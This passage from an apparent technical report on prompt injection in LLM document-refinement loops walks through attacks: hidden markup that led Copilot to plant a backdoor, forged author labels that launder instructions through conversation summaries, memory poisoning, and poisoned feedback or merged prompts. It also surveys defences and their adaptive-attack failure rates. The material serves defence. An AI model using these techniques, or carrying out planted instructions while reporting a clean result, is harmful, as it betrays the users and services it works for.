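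A document editor can have the same gap. Depending on how the editor extracts text from a file, the prompt may include resolved comments, deleted passages that the file still tracks, and image descriptions. The owner may not see any of these on screen when they press the button.

One remedy is to remove hidden text before it reaches the model. GitHub says in its documentation that it does this for its Copilot cloud agent, giving HTML comments as an example. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* that the filter was incomplete. The filter removed HTML comments, but for one of the other kinds of markup that browsers don't display, it deleted the outer tags and left the text inside, which is where Trail of Bits put its instructions.

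The visible part of the Trail of Bits issue asked for Spanish and French versions of a small web application that the company had built for the test. To a maintainer, it looked like any other request. Copilot added the translations and a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on the server. The backdoor was in a file that lists the exact download address of each software component. Programmers rarely read such files line by line. The attackers had made the attack hard for a human reviewer to notice in both the request and the result.

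Guan's result is harder to explain because the hidden instructions were in an HTML comment, the only form that Trail of Bits had found GitHub removing. GitHub also says it removes HTML comments. The filter may not have covered every route by which issue text reached the agent, or GitHub may have changed it between the two tests. In either case, a service that relies on such a filter has to test each route separately, including those through which the model itself fetches text during a round.

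A filter that removes known kinds of hidden text will miss any kind its developers didn't think of. It is safer to build the prompt only from text that the owner can see, or to show the owner exactly what the model will receive. Attacks in visible text can still work, since an owner who asks the model to address forty comments at once may not have read them all. The titles in Guan's first two attacks were visible to maintainers, and the GitLost request didn't depend on invisible text.

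### Filtering comments by author

Hostile feedback can be visible and politely worded, so GitHub has also begun to filter feedback by author. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* notes that most agents weigh every comment equally, whereas a maintainer would discount an off-topic remark from an unknown account.

The system gives each item a trust level. Merged changes rank highest, followed by content from owners, members and collaborators, then content from occasional contributors, then everything else. A maintainer sets the minimum level for a workflow, and ordinary code removes anything below it from the results the agent requests. Maintainers can also promote a single item, for instance by attaching an approval label to a stranger's useful bug report. The proposal's owner might approve a spelling reviewer's comment in a similar way.

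This kind of filter does not depend on recognising suspicious phrases, so rewording an attack doesn't defeat it. But it also removes useful feedback from strangers, and a workflow that sorts public bug reports has to read some of that feedback. GitHub Next acknowledges two further gaps. The filter does not stop an agent from putting private data in a public place, as happened in GitLost, and it lets through everything written from a maintainer's stolen account.

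GitHub's default settings would not help the proposal's owner much. On public repositories, they let through only content from collaborators and above. On private repositories, they apply no filter and treat every item as approved. Draft 123 is more like a private repository, because only invited people can comment on it. The subcontractor would count as trusted, even though the owner trusts them only with the budget section. A shared document therefore needs permissions for each collaborator and each part of the draft, as well as a boundary between members and strangers.

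### Evidence from outside coding

Most documented cases involve code, but office software offers a partial parallel. According to The Next Web, Miggo Security misled Google's Gemini in January 2026 with instructions hidden in calendar invitations. Gemini was reading a stranger's text on the recipient's behalf, so the permissions worked as they do in the coding cases, but it was not revising a draft.

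The results look worse for coding agents than they would for a simple text editor, because coding agents can often run commands and their jobs hold credentials worth stealing. A proposal editor that only returns text can't run commands and holds no credentials, but the confused deputy problem can still arise if the commenter and the person pressing the button have different permissions.

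## How injected instructions persist across rounds

Suppose the model follows the subcontractor's comment and changes the bank account number in draft 123. If the draft's owner deletes the comment the next day, everything the model and the service wrote in response to it remains.

By then the account number may be in several places. It is on the last page of the revised draft. The record of earlier rounds contains the comment and the model's reply, which may describe the new payment details as a requested change. If the service has replaced that record with a summary, the summary may list the new account among the owner's wishes. If the editor stores preferences, it may have saved the number for the firm's next proposal. And if the service uses all its customers' feedback to improve its system instructions, hostile feedback can affect other firms.

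| Where the effect remains | Who it can affect next | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The revised draft | Anyone who opens, sends or copies the draft | Restoring an earlier version or correcting the passage, in every copy |
| The retained conversation | Whoever starts the next round on that draft | Removing the comment and the model's later replies, or starting a new conversation |
| A generated summary | The same people, even after the service discards the original messages | Writing a new summary from clean records, if the service kept them |
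| Stored preferences or memory | The same user in other drafts, or the whole team if it shares a memory | Deleting the entry and anything that repeats it |
| A shared system prompt | Every user of the service | Restoring an earlier prompt and excluding the hostile feedback from the next update |

Cleaning up only one of these places may not last. If the owner restores yesterday's draft but keeps the conversation, the next round may put the number back. Clearing the conversation but keeping the draft leaves the number on the last page. To clean up properly, the service needs a record of which comments went into each round and what it saved afterwards.

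### The draft and the conversation

The wrong account number can stay in the draft without any further mistake by the model. Every round starts from the current draft, and a good editing model preserves text that nobody asked it to change, so it copies the number into each new version. If the model copied an injected instruction into the draft, it reads that instruction again in every later round.

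Asking the model to undo the change does not reliably work. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tracks models that keep returning full revisions that fail to meet explicit constraints, despite exact feedback. That work involves no attacker, but it gives the owner a good reason to check the number after asking for a correction.

The conversation history holds both the hostile comment and the model's response to it, and the response alone can continue the attack. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes an agent that read an injected instruction containing a false precondition for its task. A defence removed the instruction from the source, but the history still held the agent's earlier reasoning, which accepted the precondition and could lead it to the harmful action later. The proposed remedy also deletes the reasoning written after the injection, so the model must plan again from the user's request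 and the cleaned text. In the proposal editor, a reply confirming the new payment details could have the same effect as that reasoning.

Conversation history also influences models even without an attack. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that earlier behaviour carries over into later turns, most strongly for refusals and least for hallucinations. The patterns were largely similar in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The effect disappeared when the conversation was inconsistent. A refinement loop returns to the same document every round, so its conversation is unusually consistent.

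How long an injection influences a model seems to depend on what the attacker plants. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested four kinds of planted material on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with ten runs of ten turns for each kind. Planted preferences and instructions still affected every run at turn ten. The influence of an imposed persona fell from 90% to 10%, and the model corrected false facts every time, although two Qwen models kept them. Some of this material was in the system prompt, which has more authority than a margin comment, so a comment's influence might fade faster.

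One way to stop the carry-over is to ignore all old instructions. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests whether instructions inside a reference text from an earlier round mislead a model that is now doing a different task, and its scoring counts such instructions as invalid unless the user repeats them in the current turn. That rule suits a client's brief, but an owner who wrote "keep the tone formal from now on" in round one expects it to still apply in round five. The service can use the same record of authors that it needs for checking permissions to carry forward only the owner's standing requests.

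### Summaries that lose the author

When a conversation gets too long for the model, many services have a model summarise it and continue from the summary. This step, called compaction, can erase the difference between what the user asked for and what the model read.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested nine coding tools to see whether their conversation summaries would record a forged approval as the user's own instruction. Five of the tools turn the conversation into one long string before summarising it, with a plain-text label before each message to show who wrote it. An attacker can put an imitation label in a file or web page so that the text after it looks like a message from the user. This worked in 87% to 100% of attempts on these five tools. The other four store each message's author in a separate data field that the attacker cannot write to, and the attack never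 worked on them.

Repeated summarising did not remove the forged claim. Dabirsiaghi summarised the same conversations five times in a row, and in the tool pi, the claim was attributed to the user in 67% of them after each round. Agents also treated forged claims much like real ones. When a summary contained a forged instruction to leave a certain file alone, 92% of plans avoided the file, compared with 98% when the user had given the instruction and 6% when there was no such instruction.

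The service still has the user's real messages, so ordinary code can compare them with what the summary attributes to the user. Dabirsiaghi's version of this check caught 77% of the forgeries and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate claims. Preventing forgeries is simpler than detecting them. The service can keep authors in a separate field or neutralise imitation labels before joining the messages.

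A summary can cause problems even when it describes its sources correctly. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, observed 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the tool inserted the summary as a user message. Codex was also among the tools that resisted Dabirsiaghi's forgery. Both findings can hold because a summary can correctly attribute a line to a file, and the tool can then present the whole summary as the user's words.

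This matters when a program reads the user's messages to decide what the agent may do. In one of Fei and colleagues' tests, the user said whom to pay, a planted notice then listed a different account as plain data, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the planted account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while those derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

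A better summariser cannot fully solve this, and Fei and colleagues prove why. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a system accepts a value, such as an account number, when a legitimate source wrote the record containing it, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker wrote it. For any system that sees only the text,

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell these distributions apart. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a forged payment notice looks exactly like a real one, the distance is 0 and the system must accept both equally often. Injected instructions are easier to catch because real payment notices do not give orders to a language model, and the strongest summarisers did flag them.

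Fei and colleagues' remedy is to keep the user's messages word for word, tag them cryptographically on arrival, and give only those messages to the program that sets permissions. The agent still reads the summary. In 40 attacked test episodes, no attacker's action succeeded. The proposal editor could do something similar, since it can identify the account that sent each message. But if the owner tells the model to take the account number from an attached document, the service still needs a way to verify that the document is genuine.

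### Preferences and memory

Stored memory can carry an injected instruction beyond draft 123. If the editor saves "use this account in proposals" as one of the firm's preferences, the account number can appear next month in a proposal the subcontractor has never had access to.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this kind of persistence in October 2025 with a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. A user asked the assistant to read a web page containing hidden instructions. Nothing odd happened in that session, but the instructions entered the service's end-of-session summary. Days later, the service loaded the summary into the system instructions of a new session, and the assistant booked a trip correctly but also sent the booking details to the attacker. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days. Each user had a separate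 memory, so the attack affected only that user. Unit 42 had left Amazon's guardrails off, and Amazon says its protection against prompt attacks is effective when turned on.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured where prompt injection attacks fail when they have to persist across sessions. They gave agents a hostile request, discarded the conversation, and started a new session with only the stored files and memories. Across five models and 486 test cases, the agent stored the hostile material in 77.4% of attempts. Stored material reached the model in the later session 86.3% of the time, and when it did, it changed the outcome in 64.6% of cases. The whole attack succeeded in 41.9% of attempts on average.

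Material in files that the agent always loads reached the later session every time, while material that the agent had to search for reached it about half the time. A service can therefore limit the damage by loading preferences only when they are relevant, although it will sometimes miss legitimate preferences too. The best of the four injection detectors that Xie and colleagues tried caught only 14.8% of attacks when the text first entered the system and 36.2% when the agent later loaded the stored text.

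False facts succeeded in 73.6% of these attempts and altered preferences in only 6.8%, almost the reverse of Wang's ten-turn result. The difference is probably due to what the model could check. Wang's false facts included a wrong capital city, which a model can correct from its training. Xie and colleagues changed facts inside simulated shops, travel services and financial accounts, which a model can't check that way. A model can't verify a bank account number from general knowledge either, so Xie's result is the better guide for the proposal editor.

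In the main example in *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an agent imports a note containing an instruction to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. Even after someone removes the note, a later session produces a complete, tidy summary with the wrong recipient. Across four combinations of agent and model, rules planted in outside content changed between 59% and 76% of later decisions. In 56% of cases, the agent followed the attacker's instructions, finished the real task and showed no sign of trouble.

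These percentages overstate the chance that a random comment persists, because they count only cases in which the agent had already stored the rule, and the task included an explicit request to adopt a working convention. A smaller experiment avoids the first problem by counting every attempt. Claude Haiku 5.5 saw a web page with instructions inside an image, then started a new session, carrying over only its memory. It made the choice the attacker wanted in 40% of attempts, compared with 2.5% after a clean image.

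Planted rules faded slowly. In a separate test with Claude Code, the attack's success rate among agents that had stored the rule fell after four unrelated sessions from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini-2.5-Flash, so waiting is a poor substitute for deleting the entry. Deletion can also be incomplete, since six agents in the image experiment made the attacker's choice even though a check of their memory had not found the complete rule.

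### Evidence for a single draft

None of these experiments plants a hostile comment in one document, deletes it and then follows the document through later revisions. The argument that injected instructions can persist in the proposal editor is therefore based on ordinary software behaviour and results from related systems.

An injected account number stays in the saved draft until someone changes it, which hardly needs an experiment to confirm. The evidence on conversations, summaries and memory comes mostly from agents that write code or do office tasks. It shows that an injected instruction can still affect a model's output after its source is removed, but not how often a current model would put the injected number back if the owner restored the draft and kept the conversation. A service can measure this by planting a harmless request in a comment, deleting the comment, restoring the draft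 and checking the next few revisions.

### Poisoning a system prompt through feedback

The cases so far affect one user or one team. An injection can affect all of a service's customers if the service uses feedback to rewrite their shared system prompt. The service collects requests, the model's replies and a score for each reply, then asks a model to write a better prompt. This is also a refinement loop, with the system prompt as the draft.

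In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) attacked such a loop. They started with a one-line prompt for a helpful assistant and used gpt-4.1 both to answer requests and to rewrite the prompt, over 50 steps of ten requests each. A separate model scored the replies for helpfulness. They took the requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, using 100 for rewriting and 300 others for testing.

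The attack success rate (ASR) in this experiment is the share of the 300 test requests that got a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues report how far it rose above its starting value at the worst point:

$$\Delta \mathrm{ASR} = \max(\mathrm{ASR}_1, \dots, \mathrm{ASR}_{50}) - \mathrm{ASR}_0$$

They take the maximum because there is no standard number of steps, and a service might stop at any step and adopt its current prompt. This conservatively assumes the worst stopping point. The maximum doesn't estimate how harmful the final prompt is, and the highest of 50 measurements will usually be somewhat inflated by chance.

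| What the attacker supplied | Starting rate | Highest rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries only | 0.07 | 0.05 | -0.02 |
| Manipulated scores | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 |
| Text imitating feedback, in all queries | 0.07 | 0.30 | +0.23 |
| Text imitating feedback, with a tenth of the data poisoned | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| Text imitating feedback, in all queries, with boundaries marked | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.07 |

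Some changes differ by 0.01 from the displayed rates, presumably because of rounding.

With harmful queries alone, even the worst rewritten prompt was safer than the original. After the first batch, the model added instructions to refuse harmful requests, although its stated goal was only helpfulness. This protection depended on the scoring model, whose helpfulness scores seem to have partly reflected harmlessness. With two other scoring methods, harmful queries alone raised the rate by 0.16 and 0.18.

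Manipulated scores did the most damage. The attacker replaced the helpfulness score with a measure of harm, and the optimizer pursued higher scores even though its instructions still said to improve helpfulness. A second optimizer, Trace, produced a similar rise of 0.45. The attacker must control the scoring service or the people who supply ratings. The attack is also hard to spot because a reviewer can learn little from a bare number.

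Imitating feedback requires much less access. The attacker adds text resembling the service's scores to their own queries, with high scores on requests likely to produce harmful answers and low scores on the rest. The optimizer reads queries and feedback together and can mistake the added text for real feedback. When the real score measured correctness rather than helpfulness, this attack raised the rate by 0.48, as much as controlling the scores directly. The average helpfulness score was 0.61 without an attack and 0.57 under the basic attack, so a drop might serve as a warning.

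Zhao and colleagues' defence puts markers around each query to help the optimizer distinguish the user's text from the real feedback. This cut the rise from 0.23 to 0.07 and brought the average helpfulness score back to 0.61. The defence worked well for only a few extra tokens, but the attack in this test did not try to forge the markers. Unit 42's web page used forged markers around a conversation, which helped its instructions pass as the system's own. A service that marks boundaries should therefore first remove or neutralise imitation markers in users' text.

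### Poisoning a prompt with several contributors

Several organisations can improve one prompt together without sharing their data. Each revises the prompt using its own examples and sends the new wording to a central server, which merges the versions and returns the result to everyone. One hostile contributor can therefore influence the instructions that all the others use.

*CPInj* (Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether injected instructions persist over three rounds of merging with three contributors, one of them malicious. A hostile instruction has to survive the merge and then the honest contributors' later improvements. The attacker therefore used the same kind of optimizer as everyone else, but asked it for wording that would cause subtle errors, keep its priority through rewriting and resemble the legitimate prompt. The attacker didn't need access to the others' data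 or the model's internals.

Their attack success rate is the share of questions that change from correct to wrong, so it cannot be compared with the harmful-answer rate in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy is easier to interpret. The table gives results for PubMedQA, the biomedical question set on which Gemini and Qwen lost the most accuracy.

| Model | No attack | Attack | Attack with one of four detectors | Attack with purification |
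|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 51% | 51–64% | 72% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72% | 17% | 28–43% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 18% | 57–74% | 76% |

The damage varied widely by task. On competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o's score fell only from 67% to 64%, while Gemini's fell from 82% to 44%. These models are now old, so the table is better evidence of the weakness in the merging process than of how a current model would score.

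The detectors, which checked each contribution before the merge, were PromptGuard, DataSentinel, Attention Tracker and a language model asked to look for injections. They often helped, but accuracy was sometimes lower than with no defence. With DataSentinel, for example, Gemini's score on the mathematics problems dropped further, from 44% to 27%. Liao and colleagues think detectors struggle partly because they examine each contribution separately, and a slightly altered task description looks harmless on its own.

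The paper's own defence, purification, compares the merged prompt with the original task description and rewrites it to remove unrelated or hostile aims. It did better in most cases, but an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on PubMedQA from 72% to 49%, slightly below the 51% it scored under attack with no defence. On the other four tasks, the adaptive attack lowered scores by one to six percentage points.

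Adding honest contributors weakened the attack, but one attacker among fifteen still reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on PubMedQA. Running more rounds did not reliably repair the prompt. The model scored 59% after three rounds under attack, 21% after five and 60% after ten, compared with 75% to 77% without an attack. The malicious contributor submits a new version every round, so restoring an earlier shared prompt helps only if the server also stops accepting that contributor's text.

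## Defences in the prompt, the model and the system design

Keeping an injected account number out of the first revision takes far less work than removing it later from drafts, summaries and stored preferences. Developers have three main ways to keep it out. From weakest to strongest, they can label the parts of the prompt, use a model trained to give some sources more authority than others, or build the service so that a misled model can't do much harm. All three were designed mainly for text that the model should read but never obey, but the model has to obey feedback within its edit scope.

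### Labelling feedback and draft

Most providers accept a prompt as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the provider combines these messages into a single text before the model processes them, so the model does not receive them through separate channels. In 2025 tests on the VS Code editor, instructions in a GitHub issue could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, even though the issue text arrived in a tool message. Imitating the assistant's system prompt inside the issue was one of the techniques that helped the attack.

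To label untrusted text, developers can put markers around it, repeat the real instruction after it (the "sandwich" defence), or insert an unusual character between its words so that every fragment is recognisable as outside material. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft described the last technique in 2024 as part of a set they called spotlighting.

In the proposal editor, labels work best for the client's brief. The service can mark where the brief begins and ends, and tell the model to use the facts in it and ignore any requests. The same label would make the subcontractor's comment useless. The comment needs a more complicated label that limits its author to changing the wording of the budget section. The model then has to interpret that rule and apply it to its own output.

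Labels are easy to add, and marking boundaries removed more than two thirds of the harm in Zhao and colleagues' prompt-poisoning experiment. But labels are still only text, and Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, call such methods brittle against sophisticated attacks. They also note that in a related method, where a model first paraphrases the untrusted text, that model often carries out the injected task itself.

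### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy. They trained a model to prioritise system instructions over the user's messages, and the user's messages over text returned by tools. The model should follow lower-ranked requests that fit the higher-ranked ones and ignore those that conflict. This suits a refinement loop better than a rule to ignore all outside text. If the system message limits the subcontractor to the budget section, the model should follow the subcontractor's request to shorten that section but ignore a new account number.

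The hierarchy has only one rank for users, but draft 123 has an owner and several collaborators. If the service sends the subcontractor's comment as a user message, the comment gets the same rank as the owner's instructions. If it sends the comment as tool output, the model may ignore a valid correction.

StruQ and SecAlign, two training methods from Chen and colleagues, separate instructions from data more strictly. With StruQ, the service's code puts trusted instructions and outside data in separate parts of a fixed format and deletes any imitation of the format's markers from the data. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples where the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign uses such examples to train the model to prefer an answer that does the user's task over one that obeys the planted instruction. A comment would then have no effect if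 the service put it in the data part, but full authority if it went in the instruction part.

SecAlign also generalises unevenly. Datta and colleagues report that attacks on a coding task from the BIPIA benchmark succeeded 82.0% of the time against SecAlign and 83.0% against an undefended model. They also object that earlier tests looked for the attacker's result only at the start of the reply, although a model may do the user's task first and the attacker's afterwards. When they counted the whole reply, they found that simple attacks on another benchmark succeeded 37.98% of the time. They are promoting a rival defence, so they had a reason to look for these failures.

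Newer training methods use an attacker that changes along with the model. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other: a defender that completed office and shopping tasks with tools, and an attacker that planted instructions in the tools' output. The attacker was given the results of its earlier attempts and could revise the next one. Each model also faced older versions of its opponent, so that the defender would stay resistant to old attacks. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the defender on examples of stronger models completing tasks safely under attack.

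On a model with nine billion parameters, this cut the attack success rate from 41.3% to 0.2% and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 39.6% to 76.2%. The contest between the two models lowered the attack success rate only to 25.8%, and the safe examples accounted for the rest of the reduction. In the main test, the attacker adapted during each task, but the researchers did not retrain it against each defender. A determined attacker would do that retraining if the target were valuable enough.

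### Defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including labelled prompts, specially trained models and separate detectors, using adaptive attacks. Some attacks were automated searches that proposed a wording, scored the result and improved on the best attempts. Others came from people in a red-teaming contest. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

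*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences on 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions, summarising documents and completing code. The attacker tried to make the target model insert phishing links or advertisements, or report a false account problem or system failure. The direct attack stated the attacker's request in the document, and the combined attack added several well-known tricks. In the adaptive attack, a second model rewrote the request in ten styles, then revised it according to whether the defence had blocked it or the target model had ignored it.

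The table gives the averages when Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, does the tasks. The last column comes from a separate test, described below, on one set of questions.

| Defence | Task score without attack | Direct attack | Combined attack | Adaptive attack | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 56% | 72% | 99% | 81% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 11% | 4% | 86% | 67% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 4% | 7% | 21% | 58% |
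| DataFilter | 63% | 37% | 22% | 58% | 78% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 50% | 58% | 92% | 82% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% | 12% | 45% | 44% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 30% | 25% | 92% | 74% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 22% | 79% | 81% |

PISanitizer, which Geng helped to create, gets excellent results only when attacks aren't adapted to it. Attention Tracker blocks nearly all attacks, but it also blocks most legitimate work. SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, offers the best compromise between security and usefulness under adaptive attack, but it lowers the score on ordinary tasks by 16 percentage points.

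A defence's average failure rate across tasks can also understate the risk for an LLM that edits text. Under adaptive attack, SecAlign++ failed 8% to 12% of the time on three sets of questions answered from retrieved passages, but 35% to 44% of the time on three sets of summarising tasks. Revising a proposal is closer to summarising, because the model rewrites a whole text and can insert the attacker's material in many places.

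The last column is the most relevant to a false account number. The attacker planted false information about the question the model had to answer, so the injected text needed no instruction. Only Attention Tracker kept the rate below 44%, and its task score on these questions was zero even without an attack. Geng and colleagues conclude that neither the model nor the defence can determine whether the information is correct. Feedback creates the same difficulty with instructions, because a hostile request to change a sentence looks like a legitimate one.

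Datta and colleagues' own filter, for example, removes sentences that conflict with the trusted instruction or seem out of place beside it. If the owner's instruction is "address all the comments", a comment about the account number fits that instruction, so the filter would probably keep it.

### Injection rates for current models

The leading models resist injection much better than a small open model with a filter in front. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 in tool use were in resisting injection.

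The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives figures from that card. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

OpenAI updated its results for GPT-5.6 in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find injections. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

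These figures aren't comparable across companies, because each company chose its own attacks, tasks and number of attempts. Safeguards outside the model also matter. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without the product's safeguards and 0.5% with them. A proposal editor that calls the same model may not have those safeguards.

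These tests can also miss attacks on the proposal editor. OpenAI defines a direct attack as an attempt to override higher-priority instructions. If the editor's system instructions never mention payment details, a comment asking to change the account number doesn't override them, so a model that resists every attack in the test may still make the change.

The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with one of the defences in the table, tests models on long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

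### Why a low rate still matters over many rounds

A refinement loop gives an attacker many attempts. The subcontractor can post another comment after each failure. Even a single comment gets a new chance every time the owner runs a round with it still open. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

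With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The table applies the formula to that rate and to OpenAI's two rates for Sol.

| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Real injection attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reported February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, but the reported success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

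This is probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose one draft in a hundred is vulnerable to every attempt and the other 99 to none. The average success rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen draft still have only a 1% chance of producing any success. In general, applying the formula to the average rate gives too high an answer if the probability differs between targets but stays fixed for each one.

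Repeating the same attack word for word may also add little. GitHub found that VS Code ran its models at temperature 0, which makes replies to the same prompt more consistent, so a failed attack would tend to keep failing and a successful one would work more reliably.

An attacker who learns from each failure raises the result instead, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. In PIArena's undefended tests, rewriting the attack raised the success rate from 56% to 99%. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 63%. A service needs to measure attack success over as many attempts as its limits allow, with an attacker that can see the revisions.

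### Limiting what a misled model can do

If some attacks will succeed, the service should be designed so that they gain the attacker little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this approach in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). Once a model has read untrusted text, they argue, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can give reliable guarantees, so their six patterns give up some generality.

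Two of the patterns suit a feedback box. In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions. In context minimisation, the service drops the user's original words from the prompt once it has translated them, so they can't influence later steps.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows more varied tasks. It works in four steps:

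1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program for the task.
2. When the program needs something from an outside document, a quarantined model with no tools reads the document and returns only the value requested, such as a date or an email address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy written in ordinary code.

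A hostile document can still make the quarantined model return a wrong value, but the document can't add a step to the program, and the policy can block the wrong value from reaching a sensitive tool. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

CaMeL works well in the proposal editor when the owner types "shorten the budget section", because the privileged model can plan the whole job from that instruction. It works poorly when the owner presses "address all comments", because the plan then depends on the comments, which the privileged model must not read. The service has to let commenters choose the edit without giving them control over the program that carries it out.

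Ordinary code can also contain mistakes. VS Code asked for confirmation before its agent opened an unfamiliar web address, but the check matched patterns in the text instead of parsing the address properly, so a hostile site could pass as a trusted one. VS Code also let users keep or undo each file edit, but only after the agent had changed the file, so an edit to a settings file could start a program before the user had reviewed it. GitHub fixed the address check and stopped the agent from editing files outside the user's project. If the proposal editor asks the owner to approve a change, it should hold the revision back until the owner answers, especially if clients can see the live draft.

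### A two-step proposal editor

One workable design applies both patterns from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues to the comments on draft 123. It interprets the feedback in one step and changes the draft in a separate step.

The first model reads one comment and a list of section numbers. It has no tools and no access to the draft text, earlier rounds or private remarks. It returns an edit request with fields for operation, section and strength. The operation must be one of six: shorten, expand, simplify, correct the spelling, make more formal, or make friendlier. The strength is slight, moderate or strong.

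Ordinary code then checks that every field holds an allowed value. It takes the commenter's identity from the login record and looks up which sections that person may change. If the request passes, the code sends the second model the current text of the section and an instruction the developers wrote in advance, such as "Shorten this section by about a third". The second model never receives the comment and has no tools. It returns only the revised section, which the code puts into the stored proposal.

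| Subcontractor's comment | Edit request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the budget section | Shorten, budget, moderate | The second model revises the section |
| Make the schedule sound friendlier | Make friendlier, schedule, slight | The code refuses, because the schedule is outside the subcontractor's permissions |
| Change the account number on the last page | No matching operation | The comment waits for the owner |
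| Mention our work for the port last year | No matching operation | The comment waits for the owner |

Even if the subcontractor's comment takes over the first model completely, the model can produce only 18 valid requests (six operations × three strengths × one permitted section), all of which the subcontractor could have made openly. This limit doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection, so further attempts don't weaken it. Because each request comes from one comment, the service can also record who caused each change.

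The second model still reads the draft, which may contain planted instructions if the subcontractor wrote the budget section. Those instructions could lead the model to spoil the section or drop the sentence that caps expenses, so checks on the finished revision need to catch such changes. The model can't send the proposal, change the last page or reveal the owner's lowest price, because it has neither the tools nor the information to do so.

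The main loss is flexibility. The comment about the port is useful feedback, but it falls outside the six operations, and no fixed list will cover every fact a reviewer might want to add. The operations also exclude requests to move an argument, follow the style of an old proposal or make the budget agree with the schedule. The developers could add an operation for the budget request and show the second model the schedule, provided the subcontractor may read it, but every addition gives the writer of a hostile comment more options.

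Quality may suffer even when a comment fits the fixed list. "Cut the second paragraph, because the client already knows the history" becomes "shorten, moderate", which loses the reason. The list removes the kind of detail that made specific feedback more useful than generic feedback in Madaan and colleagues' experiment. The design also needs two model calls per comment, although the first is short.

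A free-text field in the edit request would recover much of the detail, but it would also carry the attacker's words to the second model. A better exception is to let the owner write free-form feedback, since the owner is already allowed to change the whole proposal. The owner can also handle pending comments by reading each one and restating the request. But if the owner pastes in a client's email, the client's words reach the model with the owner's permissions.

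## Checking the revised text before it is saved or shown

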